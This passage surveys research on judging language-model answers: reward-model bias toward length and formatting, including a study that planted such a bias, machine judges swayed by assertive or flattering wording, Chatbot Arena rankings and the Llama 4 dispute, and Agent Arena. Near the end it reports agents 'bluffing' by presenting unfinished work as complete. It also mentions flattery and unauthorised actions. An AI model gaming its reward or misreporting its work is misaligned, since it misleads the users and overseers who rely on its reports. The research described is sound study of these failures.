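The model trained on comparisons also did better on each of the other three qualities, especially coverage. It scored higher on news articles too, which neither model had learned to summarise, averaging 5.25 against the imitating model's 4.41. The higher-scoring model's summaries were 48 characters longer on average, and scores rose with length. At the rates of increase Stiennon and colleagues estimate for the two models, the extra length would account for between a fifth and a half of the difference.

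These scores are good evidence that training on comparisons can improve a system by a measure other than winning comparisons, because the rubric defines each score without mentioning another summary. If raters scored each summary with no other in view, the improvement carried over to separate evaluation. The evidence is weaker if they scored several summaries of the same post in succession, since they could remember the others.

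In either case, raters had the original post, so they could see what a summary left out. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries to serve people who read them instead of the post, and those readers can't see what is missing. The model improved most on coverage, which is what such readers are least able to judge. Before comparing two summaries, raters had to write down what each seemed to mean without looking at the post. This revealed ambiguities they might have missed once they knew the story, but it couldn't reveal omissions.

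The scores also compare whole systems, not individual summaries. In the translation study, the two modes agreed about systems but often disagreed about single passages.

A higher reward doesn't always mean a better summary, either. Stiennon and colleagues trained several language models, each with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. At first, raters liked the summaries more as the reward rose. Eventually they liked them less, even though the reward model kept predicting improvement.

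One of the reward model's errors was a bias towards longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit made the summary longer, a separate group of raters preferred the new version about 89% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher about as often. When an edit made the summary shorter, raters preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about two-thirds of the time.

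### How a preference for lists spreads

A reward model can learn to favor formatting in the same way. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two answers and choose one. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the winning answers and 31.7% of the losing ones. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the winning answers and 4.5% of the losing ones. These gaps don't prove that users voted for the formatting, because stronger models may use more of it.

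Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of such a pattern on a reward model. They started with about 72,000 comparisons based on GPT-4's scores, removed all those that contained lists or bold text, and then added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred answer had the formatting. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of answers for each kind of formatting. The two answers in a pair were the same except that one had its list or bold text removed, so an unbiased model should favour each version about half the time.

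| Share of added pairs | Formatted version wins: lists | Formatted version wins: bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

With 200 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about five to seven points. The first rise for bold text, from 57.5% to 61.0%, is within that margin, but the increases for both kinds of formatting are far larger at a share of 0.70%, which is at most about 500 pairs.

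The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why so few are enough. Suppose a reward model gives an answer a score for its content plus a bonus w if it contains a list. When two answers have the same content, their content scores cancel in the subtraction, so the model can lower its loss only by raising w. The other comparisons contain no lists, so they don't lower w. In ordinary training data, some answers with lists lose, which limits the bonus.

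Training a language model against the score can then turn a slight preference among raters into a large change in the model's answers. If 55% of raters prefer the version with a list, the fitted bonus for a list is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Best-of-n would choose the list every time the content was equally good. Training with a penalty of weight β, if it reached its optimum, would multiply the odds of a list by exp(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is 7.4, so a model that used lists in half its answers would use them in 88%.

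Zhang and colleagues tested this step with an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta. The model wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model picked the best and worst, and the researchers used DPO to train the language model on those pairs. The language model already used lists and bold text often, and training with the biased reward models made it use them more. The researchers argue that a language model can change its format more easily than it can improve its content, so training changes the format first.

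Zhang and colleagues planted the bias themselves, so their experiment shows how a bias spreads, not that joint evaluation creates one. People who see one answer may like lists too, since formatting is easy to judge without a comparison. The risk for users is that a nearly unanimous vote for a list in side-by-side comparisons, as with the spelling mistake, may reflect a difference that someone reading a single answer barely notices.

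Detailed ratings may offer some protection against rewarding format or length. Winning and losing answers differed less in format when GPT-4 scored qualities such as honesty and helpfulness than when it just chose between answers, although the two cases also involved different questions and answers. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model trained to predict verbosity as a separate score is less likely to give answers credit for length alone. In their ratings, the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06.

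### Comparing answers to different questions

Ordinary comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't show whether the better answer to one prompt is as good as the better answer to another. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters two prompts, each with one answer, and asking which answer serves its own prompt better. In their example, one prompt asks for four fruits and the other asks for beach activities. The first answer wins because it lists four fruits, while the second gives advice to wear sunscreen and not to litter.

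Bansal and colleagues collected 2,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries and answers to general requests for help. Some comparisons were between two answers to the same prompt, and others were between answers to different prompts. Raters could choose between two answers that had both won their same-prompt comparisons, and between two that had both lost.

| Agreement between two raters | Same prompt | Different prompts |
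|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 69% | 62% |
| General requests | 70.1% | 68.8% |

The task was somewhat harder for summaries, perhaps because raters had to read two posts and allow for one being more difficult to summarise.

These comparisons recover some information about level. In a dataset the size of HelpSteer2, enough of them would reduce the number of unknown constants from 10,681, one for each prompt, to one. The scores could then show, for example, that an answer about boiling eggs serves users better than an answer about tax, but not whether users are satisfied with either.

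When the two answers respond to different questions, the comparison also gives the rater less help in spotting omissions. An answer about taxes, for example, won't remind anyone that an answer about eggs lacks a note about altitude. The rater has to judge each answer against its own prompt, which should make the process more like rating each answer separately. But the rater still sees both answers, and an excellent one could make an adequate one look poor.

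Bansal and colleagues don't use the comparisons to predict satisfaction. They use them to train a language model with a variant of DPO, which compares two prompts and answers by how much training has changed their joint probability:

score = β × log(new probability of prompt and answer / old probability of prompt and answer)

Because a joint probability is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer given that prompt, the score splits into two parts:

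score = β × log(new P(answer given prompt) / old P(answer given prompt)) + β × log(new P(prompt) / old P(prompt))

The second part is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it can act as the constant that ordinary comparisons leave unknown. But it does not affect what the model writes once a user has typed the prompt. Given the poor beach answer, training could make the beach question less probable without making a better answer more likely.

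The method improved answers in tests by Bansal and colleagues. Its win rate against reference answers to the same prompts was 5.2 points higher than ordinary DPO's for summaries and 3.3 points higher for general requests. These results again come from comparisons between answers.

To turn linked scores into predictions of satisfaction, a developer would need some ratings from people who saw only one answer. Suppose these people give an average rating of 3 out of 5 to answers that score 1 on the common scale, and 4 to answers that score 3. If satisfaction rises in a straight line, answers that score 2 should average 3.5. Hsee and Zhang's results with the poetry book give reason to doubt this, since happiness rose steeply between 0 and 80 sales and hardly at all after that. The developer would therefore need ratings across the whole range of scores, including ratings of answers bad enough to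 be useless.

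## Irrelevant features and machine judges

Ratings from people who each saw only one answer are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now get many judgements from language models. According to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), developers can use a machine's choices between two answers to evaluate or train models. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) notes that other uses, such as grading students' work, need an absolute score for a single answer.

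A developer can switch a machine judge from joint to separate evaluation by deleting one answer from its prompt. A person who has seen a rival answer may remember it, but a language model starts each new prompt with no record of the last one, so the same judge can work in both modes without one affecting the other. The developer still has to choose a mode, and the judge's errors in that mode end up in the training data.

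### A confident wrong answer

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how easily irrelevant features, which they call distractors, sway a machine judge in each mode. They used three distractors, which were an assertive tone, long-winded wording and flattery.

The researchers took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers by six older language models. They recorded which answer the judge ranked lower and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite that answer to add a distractor, with instructions not to change facts or correct mistakes. They then asked the judge to compare the pair again and counted the verdict as flipped if the rewritten answer ranked higher.

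One question is about how many passengers boarded a bus at the terminal. Half of them get off at the first stop and 4 people get on, then 6 get off and 8 get on at the second stop, which leaves 25 on the bus. The correct answer is 38. The original answer gives 15, and the assertive version reads, "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

The judges were four open models, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. In pairwise judging, they saw both answers and could choose one or call a tie. Tripathi and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders and combined the results. In single scoring, the judges scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the answer with the higher score won.

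A separate test of ties used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote answers that obeyed every rule, then added distractors without breaking any rules. The judges were told to consider only the rules, so the right verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Flips, pairs | Flips, single scores | Ties, pairs | Ties, single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
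| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

On average, verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise judging and 9% under single scoring. The three distractors were about equally effective, and the larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

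A flip is a change from the judge's earlier verdict, which may have been wrong. Tripathi and colleagues compared the rewritten answers with the originals and not with a neutral rewrite, so some of the 35% may reflect sensitivity to any rewording. Frequent ties could also make single scoring look robust, because a judge that gave every answer a 7 would never flip.

Another experiment suggests that ties are only part of the explanation. Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all the formatting rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, then made the rule-breaking answer more assertive. The two larger judges became much less likely to pick the compliant answer when comparing the two side by side, especially if the other broke only one or two rules. When they scored each answer separately, their accuracy barely changed. A judge that gave both answers the same score would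 have failed this test, because it had to score the compliant answer higher.

### Resisting tricks and detecting differences

A judge is robust if its verdict stays the same when only an irrelevant feature changes, and sensitive if it can pick the better of two similar answers. Changing the protocol can improve robustness but reduce sensitivity, or the reverse.

Suppose a judge's impressions of two answers are 6.2 and 5.9, and the first answer is better. If the judge scores each answer separately and rounds to whole numbers, both get a 6. If it compares them as a pair, it correctly picks the first. Now suppose an assertive tone raises the judge's impression of the second answer by 0.4, to 6.3. Both scores are still 6, because rounding also hides the irrelevant effect of tone, but the pairwise judge now picks the worse answer.

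Stronger judges lose information in this way too. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer alone and by comparing the two. The single scores could range from 0 to 100, but GPT-5 used only about 20 values, and 59.8% of pairs tied. When it saw both answers, only 3.9% tied. In 3,662 pairs, the single scores tied although the dataset's reference scores favoured one answer. GPT-5 picked a winner in nearly all of these when it compared the answers directly, and 78.5% of those winners matched the reference.

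Landesberg doesn't describe the reference scores as human judgements, so they may not reflect what people prefer. Pairwise judging also lost its advantage in a stricter test of choosing the best of four answers, which accounted for the amount of computation used.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, measured both properties with the same judges. They used 319 deceptive pairs, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it, and 1,131 human judgements of ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human verdict.

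| Judge | Deceptive, single scores | Deceptive, pairs | Ordinary, single scores | Ordinary, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Single scoring did better than pairwise judging on deceptive pairs but worse on ordinary ones. For GPT-4o, the advantage on deceptive pairs was only about two points, or six pairs, which could be chance. Ties probably account for part of the gap on ordinary pairs, because Jeong and colleagues used the judge's scores as given for those pairs. For the deceptive pairs, they used finer scores based on the probability of each possible rating, so coarse rounding can't explain why single scoring did better.

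Which protocol is more accurate overall depends on what share of pairs are deceptive. If these accuracies held in a mixture of both kinds, single scoring with GPT-4o mini would be more accurate when more than about 35% of pairs were deceptive. With GPT-4o, it would be more accurate only above about 90%.

Training could raise that share, because a language model trained on a judge's verdicts learns to produce whatever the judge prefers. Tripathi and colleagues tried a simple version of this by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose sharply in a ranking based on pairwise verdicts and moved less in one based on single scores.

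Pairwise judges often identify the flaw in a deceptive answer but still choose that answer. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the chosen answer's weaknesses. This suggests that the judge often erred in weighing those weaknesses against the answer's attractions.

Their remedy is to have the judge analyse each answer by itself, then give it both analyses and ask it to choose. This resembles Hsee and Zhang's advice to listen to loudspeakers in separate rooms. It raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on deceptive pairs from 68.0% to 78.1%, level with single scoring. On ordinary pairs, accuracy fell from 67.2% to 64.1%, still above the 61.7% for single scoring.

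### Scores that change between runs

Single scoring can also be unreliable, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and so may score the same answer differently each time. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 model judges score answers to 5,000 prompts ten times each. The most consistent judges gave an answer its most common score 70–80% of the time, and some did so only 40–50% of the time.

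The scores were also poorly calibrated, bunching near the top of the scale. On a ten-point scale, two of the stronger judges gave averages between 7 and 8 even to answers that GPT-4 had rejected. When the scale went from five points to ten, the share of pairs in which Llama 70B scored GPT-4's preferred answer higher rose from 50.1% to 61.2%, and the share of ties fell from 42.5% to 27.1%. A finer scale therefore reveals some of the differences that a coarser one records as ties, and it probably would have done the same with the Alpaca raters.

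Developers can avoid the randomness by using the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible score:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If a judge gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the weighted average is 7.4 every time. Tripathi and colleagues scored single answers in a similar way, so random variation between runs is unlikely to have affected their comparison. But the method makes some judges less accurate. On pairs with a known preference, Girrbach and colleagues found that it raised Phi-4's average accuracy from 74% to 80% but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 74% to 64%, though both models have 14 billion parameters.

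### Verdicts that depend on the order

Pairwise verdicts can change when the same two answers swap places. *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that judge edited images. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, gave contradictory verdicts on 25.5% of pairs. Two smaller models did so on 44.1% and 54.7%. Choosing at random would produce contradictions on half the pairs.

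Average accuracy can hide how often a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers. The least consistent judge had nearly the same accuracy in both orders, 51.3% and 51.5%. Whenever a judge's verdict changes with the order, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so those pairs always average 50%. The figures imply that even when this judge's verdict stayed the same, it was right only about 53% of the time, compared with about 71% for the largest judge.

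*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison in both orders and, if the verdict changes, calling it a tie or sending the pair to a person. This doubles the number of comparisons. With the image judges, counting changed verdicts as ties would also turn a quarter to a half of the pairs into ties, so pairwise judging would lose much of its advantage in separating similar options.

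A judge's preference between two answers can also depend on which other answers it sees. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one of the three. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on where the replaced answer appeared. Some of these reversals could be ordinary inconsistency. In another test, 8–11% of the preferences were circular, with A beating B and B beating C, but A failing to beat C. Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce this pattern, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C.

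Bai and colleagues used each protocol for a different purpose. They trained their reward model first on written evaluations of single images, then on about 4,000 pairs with a known preference. The model scored the two images in a pair separately, and training rewarded it for scoring the preferred one higher. When they used the model to train image generators, it again scored one image at a time. A batch of 24 images needs 24 scores this way, whereas comparing every pair would take 276 judgments, or 552 if each pair were judged in both orders.

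Bai and colleagues found that a reward based on the Bradley–Terry formula pushed scores towards the ends of the scale, because the reward kept growing as the gap between two scores widened, even after the model had ranked the pair correctly. They replaced it with a reward that stops growing once the gap is large enough. In two image-generation tests, the finished model gave tied scores to 12.2% and 20.7% of pairs, compared with 40.9% and 56.6% for the model they started from. Training with pairs thus seems able to make single scores more discriminating, although the earlier training on written evaluations may explain part of the change.

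### From machine verdicts to people

Jeong and colleagues used verdicts from people who chose between two answers, so those verdicts can't show which machine protocol better predicts how someone who sees only one answer will feel about it.

Girrbach and colleagues come closer, because they compared machine judges' scores for single answers with ratings that people gave on a five-point scale. On one benchmark, the four larger judges' scores correlated at 0.44 to 0.47 with people's ratings, and at 0.69 to 0.72 with GPT-4's ratings of a larger set of answers. The models may have biases in common that people don't share, though human ratings are also noisier. Girrbach and colleagues didn't test pairwise judging against these ratings, and they don't say whether the people had seen other answers.

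A good correlation can come mostly from differences between questions. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5's single scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Such scores are a weak basis for choosing between two answers to the same question. They could still help predict satisfaction, because they contain information about which questions get good answers, and ordinary comparisons leave that out.

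If the evaluability hypothesis is right about tone, people should give tone more weight in separate evaluation, but the machine judges gave it more weight in joint evaluation. This may be because the formatting rules were in the prompt, so a judge with one answer could check it against them directly. Jeong and colleagues also cite psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by relying on limited information, so joint evaluation could distract people too.

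A user who asked about the bus and received only the "indisputable" answer would have to do the algebra to find the mistake. A machine judge's low score for that answer would correctly reflect the arithmetic error, but it could badly underestimate the user's satisfaction.

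## Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 entry

Chatbot Arena collects votes from people judging answers to their own questions. These people know what they wanted from an answer, which must be inferred when a paid rater or a machine does the judging. The research group LMSYS launched the site in May 2023, and it later became LMArena and then Arena.

In each comparison, which the site calls a battle, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and Contrary Research reports that votes cast after the names are revealed don't count towards the ranking. The voters are real users, but they are still doing joint evaluation.

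### From votes to a ranking

Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. A reward model gives a score to each answer, but Arena gives one score to each language model, which covers all its answers. The site reports these scores on the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

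A model with a ten-point lead over another wins 51.4% of their battles, and one with a 100-point lead wins only 64%. Arena scores, like a reward model's, have no natural zero, so a score of 1400 doesn't show whether people were satisfied. Because of distinction bias, a user who sees only one answer may notice even less of the difference between two models than the votes suggest.

genai4a11's *Chatbot Arena*, an online guide, lists four voting buttons: one for each model, "Tie" and "Both are bad". The last one adds a rough judgement of level, which an ordinary comparison lacks. A voter who has received two useless answers can say so without having to pick the less useless one.

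The Bradley–Terry model can't make much use of this information because it estimates only differences between models. Suppose that in 100 battles about poems, one model wins 50, the other wins 30, and 20 are ties. In another 100 battles, about tax, the wins are the same, but voters call both answers bad in the remaining 20. If each of those 20 votes counts as half a win for each model, the first model leads by 70 points on both topics, even though a fifth of the people who asked about tax got no useful answer. Arena acknowledges that a tie can mean two strong answers or two weak ones, and that treating every vote as a simple win or loss loses this distinction.

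A count of "both are bad" votes for each model would therefore give a developer information that the ranking doesn't. It would still miss some failures, because a voter who dislikes both answers may choose the less bad one, and a bad answer that loses to a good one is recorded only as a loss. The count would also be affected by showing the answers side by side, since two answers that contradict each other may make a voter distrust both, even if the voter would have accepted either one alone.

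### Meta's two Mavericks

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. Meta's announcement, quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, gave a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users assumed the ranking applied to the model they could download, but found that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on the leaderboard.

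LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and adding the public version to the site. It said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, but it didn't say that the results differed from those of the freely available model. When The Verge asked, Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions.

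*Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports that the public version ranked well behind the top models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google once enough people had voted on it.

The published battles show that the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, studied how such features relate to votes across the site. They used a Google model to classify the tone of the answers in each conversation, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive answers beat them 59% of the time. Slightly negative answers won only 36% of the time against neutral ones, but very negative answers won 54%. Chen and colleagues think this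 is because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, formatting, emoji and tone, the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking, as did xAI's Grok-3, while Anthropic's more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. After accounting for the other features, they found almost no relationship between the number of emoji and votes (a coefficient of −0.004, compared with 0.238 for length). The length and enthusiasm of the experimental version's answers probably raised its score more than the emoji did, though emoji were their most conspicuous feature. These coefficients are averages over many models, so they can't show what won votes for this one.

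The case is poor evidence about joint and separate evaluation because the two Mavericks were different models. Their answers may have differed in accuracy and completeness as well as style, and any of these could have affected their ranks. Also, no separate group rated the experimental version's answers one at a time. People might have enjoyed its cheerful tone just as much without seeing another answer, since tone is easy to judge alone. Testing this would require a plain and a chatty version of the same answer, with the same facts. Some people would compare the two, and others would rate only one.

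### Private tests and new rules

In March 2024, LMSYS (2024) published rules that limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could download, access through a programming interface or use as a service. After the Llama 4 dispute, LMArena promised to update its policies. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, requires a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. Arena's later copy of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this requirement.

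Companies can still test several variants under anonymous labels before choosing which to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an analysis of 2 million battles and 243 models, argues that an undisclosed policy let a few favoured companies test many variants in private and release only the best. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed.

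Testing many variants can inflate a score even if every company has the same access. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of five points. The highest score will on average be about eight points too high, by luck. Fresh votes after release correct this, and since September 2025 Arena has marked a model's score as preliminary until the model has enough of them, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

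If one variant wins because voters prefer its longer answers, though, fresh votes won't correct for that, and the variant will keep winning after release. The company will have chosen the variant that does best in joint evaluation, which may not be the one users would rate highest if they saw only one answer.

### Taking style out of the score

LMSYS had begun to adjust for style before the Llama 4 dispute. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) starts from a puzzle: the small GPT-4o mini ranked high and Claude ranked low, which didn't match people's experience of using them. To see how much of this was due to presentation, LMSYS added four features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

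P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength of A − strength of B + style)))

style = 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold text

LMSYS calculates each feature by dividing the difference between the two answers by their total, then normalises the result to make the coefficients comparable. The same 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore count for much more when the answers are short. Before normalisation, the length feature is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

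The program estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients from the same votes. When two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has a 56% chance of winning, while an answer with one standard deviation more lists has only a 51% chance. These figures assume that one unit of a normalised feature is one standard deviation.

The coefficient for lists was 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the formula, but fell to 0.031 when length was included. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so some of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for length. Length may also partly explain the earlier finding that lists were more common in winning answers than in losing ones.

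Suppose model A wins 55% of its battles against model B, and A's answers are always one unit longer. A's lead is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, but length accounts for 0.25. The adjusted lead is −0.05, so the formula predicts A would win about 49% of battles if the answers were equally long.

The table shows how the overall ranks of some models changed. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
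|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five models, four of them in the table, shared sixth place before the adjustment and ended up between fourth and eighteenth. The result also depends on which features count as style. Claude 3 Opus rose to eighth when LMSYS adjusted only for formatting, but only to tenth when it also adjusted for length. On prompts the site classifies as hard, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first.

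LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer answers that are also more likely to be correct. If voters reward the correctness, the formula can attribute some of their votes to length, and the adjustment then removes points the model earned for substance. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials, in which it could change an answer's length or formatting without changing its content.

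### Style as something users want

The adjustment also treats style as separate from quality, and many users would disagree. Numbered steps can make a recipe easier to follow, and someone with a worrying test result may need a kind tone. LMArena says it is "a positive thing" when data from the site helps companies optimise models for the preferences of millions of people. On this view, a company improves its model by making it friendlier.

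The right style also varies with the request. An insult is usually a bad answer, but it is a good one when someone asks for a roast. The formula, however, gives each feature the same coefficient on every prompt. Arena found in August 2025 that response style had different effects on its web search leaderboard, and went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula there while it studied them.

The unadjusted score predicts which model will win votes as it is. If a developer can change the style later with an instruction, the score adjusted for style is more useful, because it estimates which model would win if both wrote in a similar style.

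Neither score measures separate evaluation, because both come from the votes of people who saw two answers. Style control only removes the average effect of style from those votes. If someone who sees one answer gives more weight to layout and tone than a voter does, as the evaluability hypothesis suggests, removing the effect of those features moves the score further from that person's satisfaction. Removing the effect of length could instead bring the score closer, because a long answer gains in a battle when voters can see what the short one left out. A developer can't tell from battles alone which effect is larger.

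### Which reward models produce winners

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) also used Arena's votes in an early study of whether a reward model's test results predict what it does in training. Their paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), introduced a set of tests called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part checked how well reward models predicted 16,038 Arena votes. Another checked whether they preferred correct answers to incorrect ones on questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer.

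The researchers then used nine reward models to train nine copies of the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The original model generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. For each prompt, the researchers paired the top-ranked answer, as the preferred one, with a lower-ranked answer, as the rejected one. They trained the copies on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, the method NVIDIA's researchers had applied to their raters' choices. For six days in September 2024, Arena users compared the nine trained models with one another and with three unaltered models, and cast 12,190 votes.

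The best of the nine scored 1216 and the original model scored 1178, so the best would win about 55% of battles between them. Four of the nine scored lower than the original, but by less than the margin of error. Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost nine times as large, scored 1228. Training on 8,000 pairs can't have given the small model much of the information in the large one, yet it closed most of the gap between their scores.

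The share of individual Arena votes that a reward model got right predicted these scores best. How well it ranked language models overall had almost no relationship with the scores. Among these reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, the benchmark on which NVIDIA tested its own reward model, tended to produce worse results.

*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the team's summary, shows that a reward model can rank language models accurately yet predict individual votes poorly. On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 language models almost exactly as voters did, with a correlation of 0.95. But it agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes, and the language model trained with it scored 1173, no better than the original. The translators' judgements also agreed more about systems than about single passages.

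The tests also included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which favours the longer answer. It matched 59.8% of votes on hard prompts, more than some of the trained reward models. When only one of the two answers was correct, it picked that answer just 46% of the time. Length therefore helps predict how Arena voters will choose, but not whether an answer is correct.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their best measures and the final scores. With only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures tends to inflate the reported figure. Frick and colleagues also caution that their results come from a single language model and training method.

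The outcome was itself a set of pairwise votes, which is the larger problem for predicting satisfaction with a single answer. Reward models that matched Arena votes produced language models that Arena voters liked. If comparing answers makes people overvalue length, the test and the outcome would share that error, and their correlation would still be high. When the researchers adjusted the outcome for style, the vote-based tests predicted it slightly less well, while the correctness tests predicted it as well as before.

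### How the ranking works in 2026

Arena still ranks chatbots by pairwise votes, but it now collects some of those votes from people who came to chat with one model. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of these single-model conversations into battles, and since May it has counted the votes in its rankings. These battles have longer and harder prompts than usual. They also don't allow a verdict of "both are bad", because Arena uses only the votes that pick a winner.

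Arena found that people in these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had already been talking to. The second bias suggests that people compare the two new answers with the ones they remember as well as with each other. Arena corrects for both biases as it does for style, by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula.

Arena now reports each model's rank along with the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow. It also publishes provisional scores from AutoEval, a reward model trained on millions of its votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* dates AutoEval to 30 July 2026. For models released after its training data stopped at the end of April 2026, AutoEval's ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. AutoEval is impressive at forecasting votes, but it provides no more evidence about satisfaction with one answer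 than the votes do. Two weeks before AutoEval, Arena had added a ranking that also takes factual accuracy into account.

A larger change came in June 2026 with Agent Arena, which ranks agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search and a command line. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and doesn't ask users to compare it with another. It records whether they approve of the result, whether they praise or complain, and how well the agent responds to corrections. It also counts technical errors. For each of these signals, a model's score is:

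effect of model = average outcome with this model − average outcome across all models

If users approve 70% of tasks with one model and 64% across all models, that model's effect is six percentage points. This is an A/B test with many versions, and users judge the agent under conditions close to separate evaluation. They are also judging work they wanted done. Agent Arena recorded about 160,000 tasks in one week, and writing code made up the largest share.

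Separate evaluation has its own errors. Users don't always press a button, and a model that annoys people into leaving may receive too few disapprovals. Users may also approve of flattery, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update in the month of the Llama 4 dispute. Arena reports that agents sometimes leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user with no other result to compare may approve the work without noticing the gap. Since October 2026, Arena has published a separate index that measures this kind of deception, along with unauthorised actions and false attribution.

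Arena originally measured how agents respond to corrections only by whether they fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to do well, and one that made none earned no credit. On 30 September 2026, Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it can judge. Arena says its combined index now uses four signals: task completion, praise versus complaints, response to corrections and reliable use of the command line.

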